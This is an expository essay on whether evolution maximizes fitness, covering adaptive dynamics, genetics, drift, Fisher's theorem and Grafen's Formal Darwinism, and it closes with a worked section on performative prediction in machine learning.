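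The optimization theorem remains true, because it concerns only the signs of invasion fitness. But those signs may no longer determine which types survive, and then even a correctly calculated ESS or branching point can be a poor prediction.

### Mutants in sexual populations

Diploid organisms carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. When a new variant (*allele*) arises in a population of identical residents, its carriers have one mutant and one resident copy. These *heterozygotes* are so rare that they mate only with residents, so half their offspring are heterozygotes and half are residents. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that invasion fitness therefore still predicts whether a mutant can invade a uniform population, as long as R0 counts each offspring as one-half.

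Suppose females and males in a stable population have two offspring each on average. A mutation lowers this to 1.8 in females but raises it to 2.4 in males, who win more matings. The mutation's R0 is (1.8 + 2.4)/4 = 1.05, so it spreads even though it makes females less fertile.

A uniform population at an ESS can still resist every mutant, but evolution may not reach that state, because a successful invader need not replace the resident. Suppose crowding reduces every type's reproduction by the same factor and generations do not overlap, so clonal evolution would maximize uncrowded R0. Suppose also that this R0 is 8 for individuals with two copies of allele A, 9 for those with two copies of allele a, and 10 for heterozygotes. If all types reproduced clonally, the heterozygotes would take over. But with sexual reproduction heterozygotes do not breed true, and the population settles at one-third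 A and two-thirds a, where both alleles do equally well. Only four-ninths of individuals then have the highest R0, and the average is 9.33.

### The streetcar theory

Another mutation can remove this block. Suppose a third allele, B, gives its carriers the best trait whichever allele it is paired with. They have an R0 of 10, about 7 percent above average, so B spreads and eventually replaces both A and a.

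Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line and leaves each stop when new passengers (mutations) board. In *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution* (1996), he analyzed populations in which several genes affect a trait and looked for states that resist every mutant allele likely to arise in the long run. In terms of traits, such a state is a fitness maximum, an ESS or a Nash equilibrium (where no alternative trait would do better).

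Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman had developed the mathematics behind this argument, which Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, reviews. They distinguished short-term evolution, in which existing alleles change in frequency, from long-term evolution, in which new mutations move the population from one genetic equilibrium to the next. In their model, two genes determine the probability x of choosing one of two actions, and w(x, y) is the fitness of an individual with probability x in a population with average y. At an equilibrium with average x̂, a rare new allele multiplies each generation by

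w(x_m, x̂) / w(x̂, x̂),

where x_m is the average probability among the allele's carriers, whatever other alleles they have. If no new allele can invade the equilibrium, x̂ is an ESS. Conversely, if existing alleles settle at an average that is an ESS, no new allele can invade. Both results hold for any rate of recombination between the two genes. They assume a large, randomly mating population and a fitness function that is linear in the two probabilities.

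Franz Weissing extended the long-term theory to nonlinear fitness functions and other mating systems in *Genetic versus phenotypic models of selection* (1996), but he saw little hope of a similar result for populations that retain several types. Many systems have no long-term equilibrium, and where one exists, a series of gene replacements may not lead to it.

Resistance to malaria is a human example of a block and its possible removal. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, but two copies cause severe disease, so the allele can neither disappear nor take over where malaria is common. Hemoglobin C, another allele of the same gene, protects best in two copies, which cause only mild illness. In Burkina Faso, David Modiano and colleagues reported in 2001 that one copy reduced the risk of clinical malaria by 29 percent and two copies by 93 percent. They therefore expected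 hemoglobin C to replace the sickle-cell allele in central West Africa in the long run, if nobody controlled malaria.

Close to the ESS, inheritance can still keep a population from reaching it exactly. Suppose the best trait value is 2, residents are at 1.96, and each copy of a new allele adds 0.05. Heterozygotes, at 2.01, are closer to the optimum than residents or individuals with two new copies, at 2.06, so both alleles persist. Metz and Geritz accept this imprecision because real populations consist at best of trait values scattered around an ESS.

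Genetics can also change the ESS itself if the trait affects inheritance. Van Cleve describes a model in which the environment switches between two states every 50 generations and one gene controls the mutation rate of another. If the two genes are always inherited together, the ESS is a mutation rate of about 1 in 50. The ESS rate falls as recombination between the genes increases, and beyond a certain level of recombination it drops abruptly to zero.

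### Branching when mating is random

Sex is a more serious problem for the branching prediction. In the standard competition model with σα = 1 and σK = 2, clones at −0.5 and 0.5 coexist and evolve apart. Suppose instead that individuals mate at random and one gene determines the trait, with heterozygotes at 0 and individuals with two copies of the same allele at −0.5 or 0.5. When the alleles are equally common, half of all newborns are at 0, where competition is strongest. Their growth rate is about −0.04, compared with 0.04 for the outer types, but each round of mating produces more individuals at 0.

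The alleles can still branch. Éva Kisdi and Stefan Geritz showed in 1999, for a patchy environment, that two alleles can coexist and evolve further apart by small mutations under random mating, while the population remains one interbreeding group. When many genes affect the trait, this pattern disappears because most offspring of extreme parents are intermediate. Dieckmann and Doebeli found that such a population stays at the branching point without splitting if mating is random. When they let mating preferences evolve, a preference for similar partners could spread because it avoids producing intermediate offspring, and the population then split.

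Nick Barton and Jitka Polechová criticized this use of adaptive dynamics in 2005. They argued that a theory about clones replacing one another through rare, small mutations is a poor guide to sexual populations, which evolve largely through variation they already have. In a separate analysis of Dieckmann and Doebeli's model, they attributed much of the splitting to the limited range of traits its genes could produce.

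There is a mathematical reason to suspect such edge effects. If the trait has a bell-shaped distribution with variance σK² − σα² (here 3), competition decreases away from the center exactly as the food supply does. Every trait value then has zero fitness, so selection does not favor separate clusters.

Doebeli and Dieckmann replied that adaptive dynamics is a tool for finding the ecological conditions that favor divergence, and that mating needs a separate model. In 2007, with Hendrik Blok and Olof Leimar, they showed that populations with abundant variation can also split into clusters, but that sexual ones do so only if similar individuals tend to mate with each other. So selection favors extremes over intermediates at a branching point, but a species there won't necessarily split in two.

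### How fast small mutations change a trait

Adaptive dynamics describes the path of evolution with a *canonical equation*, which Ulf Dieckmann and Richard Law derived in 1996. For a clonal population of N individuals that each give birth at rate b, the derivation has three steps.

1. If a fraction θ of newborns are mutants, mutants appear at a rate θbN.
2. A mutant whose trait differs by a small amount h has a fitness of about D(x)h, where D is the selection gradient. If this is positive, the mutant escapes early extinction with a probability of about D(x)h/b.
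3. A mutant that escapes replaces the residents, which changes the trait by h.

Multiplying the three and averaging over all h gives

dx/dt = ½ N θ v D(x),

where v is the variance of h. The factor ½ appears because half of all mutations go in the wrong direction and fail. Metz and Geritz give a version for several traits and more general life histories:

dX/dt = N_e θ Σ G(X).

Here N_e is the effective population size, which accounts for variation in the number of offspring and equals N/2 in the derivation above. Σ contains the variances and correlations of mutational effects, and G is the selection gradient. In diploids the right-hand side doubles, because a successful allele ends up in two copies in each individual and changes the trait twice as much as it did in its first carriers, which had only one copy.

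Correlations between mutational effects can push a trait against selection for a while. Suppose selection favors an increase in one trait with strength 1 and a decrease in another with strength 0.2. If mutations affect both traits equally strongly and their effects have a correlation of 0.5, the second trait changes at a rate proportional to 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it increases. If an optimization principle ψ exists, ψ still rises along this path, but the correlations can affect which local peak the population reaches.

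The equation requires mutations to be very rare. In the beak model with σ = 1, residents at 0.5 have a selection gradient of −1.33. If a population of a million has a birth rate of 1, and one newborn in a million has a mutation of 0.01 in either direction, a successful mutant appears about every 150 time units. Each successful mutant takes over 1,000 time units to replace the residents, so several spread at once and compete. The equation then overestimates the speed of evolution. This doesn't affect the optimization principle, because the type with the highest ψ still replaces the others eventually.

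### Why a successful small mutation takes over

The derivation assumes that an invading mutant also replaces the residents. When an optimization principle exists, this holds in clonal populations for mutations of any size, because types that coexist must have the same ψ. Without such a principle, the assumption depends on the mutation being small.

Two very similar types have nearly the same effect on the environment, so the environment hardly changes as one replaces the other. The mutant's advantage also stays nearly constant, and its frequency p changes at a rate of approximately

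dp/dt = D(x) h p(1 − p).

In the beak model, for example, a mutant at 0.49 has a fitness of 0.013 when it is rare among residents at 0.5, and the old residents have a fitness of −0.013 when the mutant is common. The approximation ignores terms of order h². These matter only where D(x) is close to zero, which is why similar types can coexist near a singular strategy.

Geritz in 2005, and Fabio Dercole and Sergio Rinaldi in 2008, proved versions of this result for communities modelled by ordinary differential equations. Tadeas Priklopil and Laurent Lehmann extended it in 2020 to communities whose members differ in age, sex or other classes. The result can fail if a small change in the trait abruptly changes the population's dynamics, or if the mutation is large. Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann showed in 2001 that an invader can push the residents into a different pattern of fluctuation, in which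 the invader dies out.

### Large mutations

Large mutations help if there is an optimization principle, because they let a population leave a local peak of ψ for a higher one. Metz and Geritz point out that the population reaches the highest peak if mutations can produce any possible trait, although the right mutation may take a long time to appear.

Without an optimization principle, the size of mutations can determine the outcome. In the three-habitat model of the previous section, for example, large mutations could produce the three stable specialists even where small ones cannot. Large mutations could also establish an ESS even if small mutations would lead away from it.

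Slightly larger mutations can also make a population miss an ESS that it would reach with very small ones. *The transition from evolutionary stability to branching* examines models near this transition. As a population approaches the singular strategy in small but finite steps, a mutation can produce a pair of coexisting types. Some pairs then evolve to the ESS, but others evolve away from it, typically to a distant endpoint.

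### Many variants at once

Real populations usually contain many variants, and selection can act on them without waiting for new mutations. Lion, Sasaki and Boots (2023), in *Extending eco-evolutionary theory with oligomorphic dynamics*, describe a method for such populations that Akira Sasaki and Dieckmann introduced in 2011. It divides a clonal population into clusters of similar individuals and follows the size, average trait z and variance V of each cluster. If a cluster is narrow and bell-shaped, then approximately

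dz/dt = V × (slope of fitness at z), dV/dt = V² × (curvature of fitness at z).

The first equation determines whether the population approaches a singular strategy, and the second determines whether its variance shrinks or grows there. These are the same two conditions as in adaptive dynamics, so the branching prediction does not require rare mutations. With σα = 1 and σK = 2, the curvature at the singular strategy is 0.75, and a variance of 0.01 doubles in about 67 time units. With σα = 2 and σK = 1, the curvature is −0.75, and the same variance halves in about 133 time units.

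Existing variation speeds up evolution, so the environment may not have time to settle between steps. Invasion fitness calculated for a settled environment can therefore give the wrong direction of change in the short term. The endpoints of evolution remain the same if variation within each cluster is small.

Wider variation can also alter how a population splits. *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification* simulates two traits evolving towards a branching point where adaptive dynamics predicts that every direction of splitting is equally likely. In 600 simulations that followed each individual, populations tended to split at right angles to the direction they had come from. *Fluctuation Induces Evolutionary Branching in a Mathematical Model of Ecosystems* describes a population whose trait distribution is so wide that its tail includes types that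 can invade. Those types multiply and form a second branch, sometimes on only one side of the original population.

### Groups of relatives

When individuals move little, relatives stay together. A rare mutant then meets other mutants often, so the residents alone no longer determine its environment. Van Cleve shows how to calculate invasion fitness by averaging over all the groups in which the mutant's descendants live. In the simplest case, a mutant that helps its groupmates multiplies each generation by

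1 − c + rb.

c is how much the helper loses, b is how much its groupmates gain, and *relatedness*, r, is the probability that a groupmate of a mutant is also a mutant. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, helping spreads if r is 0.5 (the factor is 1.05) but not if r is 0.2 (the factor is 0.96). Relatedness depends on group size and movement, so the ESS does too.

Metz and Geritz note that invasion fitness still exists in such populations if mutants go through an early phase of nearly exponential growth. The test based on who can invade whom therefore still applies. But the test based on the environment needs more care, because a description of the resident population leaves out the mutants' effects on one another.

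### Drift and the sign of fitness

In a finite population, the number of offspring varies by chance, and this random *drift* can outweigh selection. Consider a population of constant size N in which one individual at a time reproduces and another dies. A single mutant with relative fitness f takes over with probability

(1 − 1/f) / (1 − 1/f^N).

In a population of 100, a mutant with a 1 percent advantage has a 1.6 percent chance of taking over, and one with a 1 percent disadvantage has a 0.6 percent chance. In a population of 10,000, the advantageous mutant's chance is 1.0 percent and the disadvantageous mutant's is practically zero. The sign of fitness is therefore a reliable guide only if the population size N is much larger than 1 divided by the fitness difference.

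Feedback between a population and its environment also changes the probability that a newcomer takes over. Han and Wang (2023), in *Effect of Feedback between Environment and Finite Population*, simulated 100 individuals of two types, each with its own resource. A single newcomer almost never took over when each type improved its own resource, even if the newcomer started with higher fitness. When each type depleted its own resource, even a newcomer that started with lower fitness could be more likely to take over than a neutral one, which has a 1 percent chance.

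### Population sizes needed for branching

Drift also makes branching slower and less certain. David Claessen and colleagues found in 2007 that small populations branch late because new branches often die out by chance while they are small, and because the population's average trait drifts randomly away from the region where two types can coexist.

Joe Yuichiro Wakano and Yoh Iwasa (2013) calculated how large a population must be by following the variance of the trait at the branching point. In a simplified version of their argument,

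dV/dt = CV² + m − V/N,

with time in generations. Selection increases the variance in proportion to the curvature C, mutation adds m, and drift removes a fraction 1/N. If N exceeds 1/(2√(Cm)), the right-hand side is always positive, so the variance grows until the population splits. In a smaller population the variance has a stable level, and the population splits only if chance raises the variance above a higher threshold.

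The table uses a curvature of 0.75 and assumes that one newborn in 100 has a mutation of 0.01 in either direction, which gives an m of 0.000001.

| Population size | Stable variance | Variance needed to split |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.0065 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
| 578 or more | None | The population always splits |

Chance has to triple the variance in a population of 500, but increase it about 30-fold in a population of 200, which takes far longer. If only one newborn in 10,000 has a mutation, the population size above which branching is certain rises from about 580 to about 5,800. Branching therefore requires larger populations when mutations are rare, as adaptive dynamics assumes. This calculation treats the distribution as bell-shaped and ignores random drift in the average trait, so the true thresholds will differ.

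Florence Débarre and Sarah Otto (2016) studied branching below the threshold in a clonal population whose size depends on the trait. Very small populations almost never branch. In somewhat larger ones, branches repeatedly form and disappear, and closer to the threshold they persist for long periods. *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* reports similar unpredictability in simulations of 200 individuals. Identical starting populations ended in three different ways, one of which was a lasting split.

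### Free fitness

Fitness does not always increase in a finite population, even when the fitness function is fixed, because drift can replace a fitter type with a less fit one. Iwasa found a related quantity that does always increase, and in 1988 he named it *free fitness*, after free energy in physics. In 2005, Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh worked out a version for populations in which mutations are so rare that only one type is present nearly all the time.

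Suppose type i has a fixed fitness f_i, and mutations between any two types are equally likely in both directions. Let p_i be the probability that the population consists of type i. In the model with one birth and one death at a time, free fitness is

Σ p_i ln f_i − [1/(N − 1)] Σ p_i ln p_i.

The first term is the average logarithm of fitness. The second is larger when the probability is spread over more types, and it matters most in small populations. Their sum increases until the odds of finding type i rather than type j reach (f_i/f_j)^(N−1). The sum describes the probabilities, so any single population can still move to a less fit type.

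For example, suppose one type has a fitness of 1.01 and ten others have a fitness of 1. A population of 100 that starts with the best type will eventually have it only 21 percent of the time, because any of the ten others can replace it. The average logarithm of fitness falls from 0.010 to 0.002, but free fitness rises from 0.010 to 0.026. In a population of 1,000, the best type is present more than 99.9 percent of the time.

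An optimization principle cannot simply replace ln f in this formula, because it only ranks types, while the odds depend on how much their fitnesses differ. Under environmental feedback, those differences can change with the resident. The formula does apply if crowding multiplies every type's reproduction by the same factor, because the ratios between fitnesses then stay constant.

For types in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, one can still construct a quantity that increases, but only after calculating how often each type will be present in the long run. If one of the types becomes impossible, this calculation must be redone, because the odds between the remaining types change. Those odds stay the same when fitnesses are fixed, so free fitness based on fixed fitnesses meets a requirement like the one for an optimization principle, that the same function must work under any constraint on the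 traits.

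## Weaker senses in which evolution maximizes fitness

Most populations probably have no optimization principle, and even where one exists, inheritance and drift can keep the best type from taking over. Yet biologists often predict traits rather well by finding those that maximize a measure of success, such as energy intake. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this a paradox because they consider the method basically flawed.

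### Why optimality models often work

The reason, given in the first section, is that biologists measure an environment that an ESS has already created, and the ESS has the highest fitness in that environment. This is true even if no optimization principle exists.

In the maturation model, for instance, the best age at maturity is 1 + 1/μJ, where μJ is the death rate of juveniles. A biologist who finds that juvenile fish die at a rate of 0.48 can correctly predict maturity at an age of about 3.1 without knowing what kills them.

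Suppose a fishery then opens and adds 0.1 to the death rate at every age. The biologist adds this to the measured rate and predicts that the age at maturity will fall to about 2.7. If crowding raises all death rates equally, the prediction is wrong. Fishing thins the population until the death rate from crowding has fallen by 0.1, so the juvenile death rate returns to 0.48 and the age at maturity does not evolve. If crowding reduces births instead, the same method works. The juvenile death rate rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the age at maturity falls from 5 to about 3.9. The biologist cannot forecast the response from the unfished population's death rates without also knowing how crowding acts.

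A biologist may need to measure only part of the environment. Gyllenberg and colleagues model a plant whose seedlings survive only in "safe sites", places free of other plants. With a single kind of seed, the best germination strategy maximizes

G / [1 − s(1 − kG − (1 − k)F)].

In the formula, G and F are the chances that a seed germinates inside and outside a safe site, k is the share of ground that is safe, and s is the yearly survival rate of dormant seeds. Let k be 0.1, and compare a cautious type (G = 0.5, F = 0.1) with an eager one (G = 0.9, F = 0.6). The cautious type wins when s is 0.8, with a value of 1.60 against 1.28, but the eager type wins when s is 0.3, with 1.01 against 0.67. Competition among grown plants drops out of the calculation, so it doesn't need to be measured. But the formula is an optimization principle only if the plants' germination strategy does not alter k and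 s.

Gyllenberg and colleagues conclude that the optimality literature is imprecise rather than wrong. Its results apply less widely than its authors suggest, and biologists have tested them only within those narrower limits. The method also assumes that the population is at an ESS, which is never exactly true. Gardner (2019) replies that biologists can derive testable predictions from an optimum without believing that any trait has reached it. This reply is a fair defense of approximate predictions in a familiar environment, but not of predictions about the fishery.

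### Four claims about maximization

"Evolution maximizes fitness" can mean several things. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims.

| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
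| Fitness of individuals | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximizes its own fitness | Selection reliably moves a population towards such a state |

The claims about mean fitness hold in simple models where one gene affects survival, mating is random and fitness does not depend on how common each type is, but they do not hold in general. In 1964 Patrick Moran constructed a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring.

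Mean fitness can also fall without any genetic complications. Suppose a fraction p of a clonal population cooperates. Cooperators have fitness 1 + 2p, and defectors, who benefit from cooperation without contributing, have fitness 2 + 2p. Defectors always have the higher fitness, so they take over. Mean fitness is 2 + p, so it falls from near 3, when defectors are rare, to 2, its lowest possible value.

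The individual version of the equilibrium claim holds in this example, because defecting is the best option for each individual once everyone else defects. The sickle-cell allele is a harder case, because people with different fitnesses coexist at equilibrium. Under the streetcar theory, such an equilibrium is a temporary stop until a suitable mutation arises. Birch points out that this defense depends on facts about each population. As Eshel and Feldman noted, selection must stay the same throughout a slow series of gene replacements, so a population that has recently colonized a new habitat may be far from the final stop.

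The theorem of Metz and colleagues does not fit neatly into the table, because ψ is neither mean fitness nor an individual's current fitness. But if the theorem's conditions hold in a clonal population, both claims about individuals follow. Every replacement raises ψ, and only the type with the highest ψ resists every feasible mutant.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

To justify the claim that evolution maximizes fitness, biologists have often cited a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, which is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness apparently cannot fall.

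George Price in 1972, and later Warren Ewens, reinterpreted the theorem so that it no longer conflicts with examples like the one above. Write the fitness of an individual with alleles i and j as β_i + β_j plus an error, and choose the average effects β that make the squared errors as small as possible. Now let allele frequencies change from P to P′, but keep the average effects at their old values. The resulting change in mean fitness is

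2 Σ (P′_i − P_i) β_i = (additive genetic variance) / (mean fitness).

This equation is exact, but it describes only part of the change in mean fitness. If half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 2, defectors have 3, and the mean is 2.5. In the next generation, 40 percent cooperate. At the old fitness values, the mean would now be 2.6, an increase of 0.1, which equals the variance in fitness (0.25) divided by the mean (2.5). But with fewer cooperators, everyone's fitness falls by 0.2, so the mean drops to 2.4.

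Several biologists, including Grafen, treat the increase of 0.1 as the effect of natural selection. Birch, like Ewens, rejects this because selection also caused the loss of 0.2 by making cooperators rarer. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests that the theorem describes what selection would do in a constant environment. "Environment" must then include the other genes in the population. For example, when heterozygotes are fittest, an allele's average effect depends on how often it occurs in heterozygotes, even if the fitness of each genotype stays the same. Birch objects that selection cannot act in such an environment without changing it, so the suggestion only restates that mean fitness rises when these complications are absent.

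*The purpose of adaptation* defends the more modest claim that Fisher's theorem explains why organisms appear to have the purpose of maximizing fitness, without implying that they achieve it perfectly. The theorem identifies what selection favors at a given moment. But it also holds in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each type that spreads has above-average fitness, yet the population makes no lasting gain in fitness.

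### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project concerns individuals rather than the population mean. It connects changes in gene frequencies with the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. Grafen starts from an equation of Price's. If w is an individual's number of offspring and p is any score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, then the average score changes by

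Cov(w, p) / (mean of w).

Grafen then compares this with an *optimization program*, which consists of a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximize. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some possible score would change, and "potential for positive selection" if selection would favor some feasible phenotype were it present. In 2002 Grafen proved four links:

- If every individual has an optimal phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
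- If all individuals are equally suboptimal, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has an optimal phenotype.

The proofs assume no mutations, fair inheritance and that all individuals face the same problem. The original versions also excluded social interactions and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social behavior using *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Andy Gardner and John Welch later proposed handling frequency dependence by treating other individuals' traits as part of the environment. The best phenotype can then change as the population changes, as in the approach of Metz and colleagues.

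Birch accepts the links but denies that they establish any of the four claims, because the absence of scope and potential is not the same as a stable equilibrium. Where the sickle-cell allele persists, gene frequencies are stable although individuals differ in fitness. Conversely, if heterozygotes are fittest and the whole population is heterozygous, everyone is optimal, but the population is not at equilibrium because random mating makes half of the next generation homozygous. The links also hold in rock-paper-scissors cycles, so they do not imply that successive changes add up to an improvement.

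Grafen himself had pointed out such genetic cases, and wrote in 2008 that the links do not directly state when to expect a population to be optimal. But in 2014 he still saw "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", which Birch considers an overstatement. In his response to commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admits some overselling and leaves open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design.

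The project has a better claim to success if its purpose is to identify the right measure of fitness. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are broadly sympathetic to its aims. Birch reports that Okasha, Paternotte and Grafen have proposed using the links to test measures of individual fitness. Inclusive fitness passes this test. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, covers fluctuating environments and populations with several classes of individuals. It derives a version of Fisher's theorem but gives no explicit results about maximization.

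### When behavior looks like maximizing a utility

In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) ask whether, when no mutant can invade a population, each individual behaves as if it were choosing the strategy that maximizes some utility function, given what the others do.

In a well-mixed population the answer is yes, and the utility is the individual's own expected number of surviving descendants. The question is harder when offspring often stay near their parents, so that neighbors are relatives. The obvious candidate is then an individual's own fitness plus its neighbors' fitness weighted by relatedness. But Lehmann and colleagues show that in a model with two individuals per site and little dispersal, some strategies that no mutant can invade do not maximize this utility, and some that maximize it can be invaded.

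The reason is that an individual choosing a strategy takes its neighbor's behavior as given, whereas a mutation can change the behavior of both relatives at once. For small changes, the two calculations give the same point where selection vanishes, but they can give different answers about whether that point is a maximum.

If selection is weak and behavior affects either fecundity or survival but not dispersal, a suitable utility does exist. For two neighbors with strategies x and y, it is

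(1 − λ)(1 − r) π(x, y) + (1 − λ) r π(x, x) + λ(1 − r) [π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

π(x, y) is the payoff to an individual that plays x against y, r is relatedness, and λ measures how strongly neighbors compete for places to breed. The three terms represent the individual's own payoff, the payoff if both neighbors behaved the same way, and the individual's advantage over its neighbor.

Suppose an individual puts effort x into using a shared resource and receives a payoff of x − xy − x². If half of all offspring disperse and one adult per site dies at a time, r is 1/3 and λ is 1/7. The three weights are then about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10, and the effort that no mutant can beat is 0.31. This lies between the selfish solution of 0.33 and the effort of 0.25 that would give both neighbors the highest payoff.

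Such a utility describes behavior at the endpoint of evolution and does not guarantee that a population reaches it. The utility is not unique, since other functions can have the same maximum. It also need not correspond to anything in an animal's brain. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan detours to reach their prey, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of vision.

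Okasha argues that biologists can still usefully treat an organism as an agent with a goal if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal, usually the organism's fitness. Some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* lack this unity because they carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm with a Y chromosome. This benefits those genes but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke also lacks unity of purpose. It forages for its own benefit by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it, which lets the parasite complete its life cycle.

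We can explain each of these traits by asking which genes benefit, but no single goal of the fly or the ant explains them all. Okasha considers such cases exceptions, because most organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. Biologists therefore have to check whether an organism has unity of purpose. This depends on conflicts within the organism rather than feedback through the environment, so a bacterium in a rock-paper-scissors cycle can have complete unity of purpose even though its population has no optimization principle.

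### From a global function to nothing

These results suggest a graded list of what "maximizing" can mean and what evidence each sense requires.

| Sense | What it means | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A global function that evolution climbs throughout | Each successful type has a higher ψ than the one it replaces, under any constraints | A well-tested model with one-dimensional monotone feedback, invasion experiments that give a consistent ranking, and correct predictions from the same ψ after the constraints change |
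| A local best response at the endpoint | No feasible alternative does better in the environment that the residents produce | Experiments in which feasible variants fail to spread when rare, and in which populations with other traits evolve towards the same endpoint |
| An as-if utility for individuals | Individuals behave as if they were choosing the best option by some measure | A function chosen in advance that predicts behavior across different sets of options, with weights that match separate measurements of relatedness and local competition |
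| Nothing | Evolution neither climbs a fixed function nor settles at a best response | Types that keep replacing one another in a cycle while outside conditions stay constant, or a lasting equilibrium at which some individuals do worse than feasible alternatives |

A global function implies a best response at the endpoint, but the reverse does not hold. An as-if utility is a further claim about individuals, and it is easy to make on too little evidence, because someone who has seen only one behavior can always invent a function that it maximizes. Even in the last row, selection favors whatever is fittest at the moment.

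Birch proposes looking for the conditions under which evolution comes close to maximizing fitness, instead of for a universal principle. If a trait comes close to maximizing fitness, something in the population's history must have allowed this, such as a mating system or a supply of mutations that removed genetic obstacles, and biologists can look for it. The same inference does not work for environmental feedback, because every ESS is the best response to the environment it creates. A well-adapted trait therefore does not show that the feedback was one-dimensional or that a fixed function increased as the trait evolved.

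## Performative prediction: models that change the data they are trained on

Machine learning has a similar feedback loop, in which a predictive model changes the data that its owner later uses to retrain it. For example, a navigation app that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. A bank that judges loan applicants by their payment patterns gives them a reason to change those patterns.

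*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority changes the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. Suppose forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so by continuity at least one forecast must equal its outcome.

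Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought this problem into machine learning in 2020, under the name *performative prediction*.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that result when the model is deployed. The risk of model θ on the data that model φ produces is its average loss, or error, on those data:

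Risk(θ, D(φ)) = average of the loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(φ).

Like ρ(X, E), this has two arguments, one for the candidate and one for the conditions it meets. The *performative risk* of a model is its risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for its own data, that is, if

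θ_S minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

The framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, much as E_X describes the environment after resident X has settled down.

The stability equation has the same form as the ESS condition X_opt(E_X*) = X*. Both describe a choice that is best under the conditions it creates. The comparison with an ESS is ours, but other researchers have connected stability to game theory. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits first and anticipates the other's response. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes the same two connections for a game between a forecaster and a second player who responds to the forecast.

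*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) restates Maynard Smith and Price's original definition of an ESS, which is a Nash equilibrium with an extra condition for ties. If a rare alternative does as well against the residents as they do against each other, the residents must do better against the alternative than it does against itself. If each set of data has a single best model, ties can't arise and the extra condition makes no difference.

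### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two concepts with a biased coin. A feature x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model predicts that outcome 1 has a chance of 1/2 + θx, and the actual chance is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x.

Here μ measures how informative x would be without any feedback, and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Predictions are partly self-fulfilling if ε is positive and self-negating if it is negative. With squared loss, the risk of model θ on the data from model φ is

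Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ².

The best model for these data is θ = μ + εφ. A stable model is the best model for the data that result from deploying it, so setting θ = φ gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) if ε is below 1/2. The table gives the results for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

| Model | Predicted chance when x = 1 | Actual chance when x = 1 | Performative risk |
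|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.143) | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.2250 |

The stable model's predicted probabilities are correct. The optimal model's are exaggerated, but they make the outcomes more predictable, which lowers the risk by more than the error raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing performative risk *learning* (fitting current data better) and *steering* (moving the data somewhere easier to predict). On the stable model's data, switching to the optimal model raises the risk from 0.2296 to 0.2411. The resulting shift in the data then lowers it to 0.2250.

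Retraining undoes this improvement. Starting from 0.25, it produces models 0.175, 0.153 and 0.146, converging to 0.143. Each new model is better than the last on the current data, but the performative risk rises from 0.2250 to 0.2273, 0.2288 and 0.2293.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events can always be computed efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

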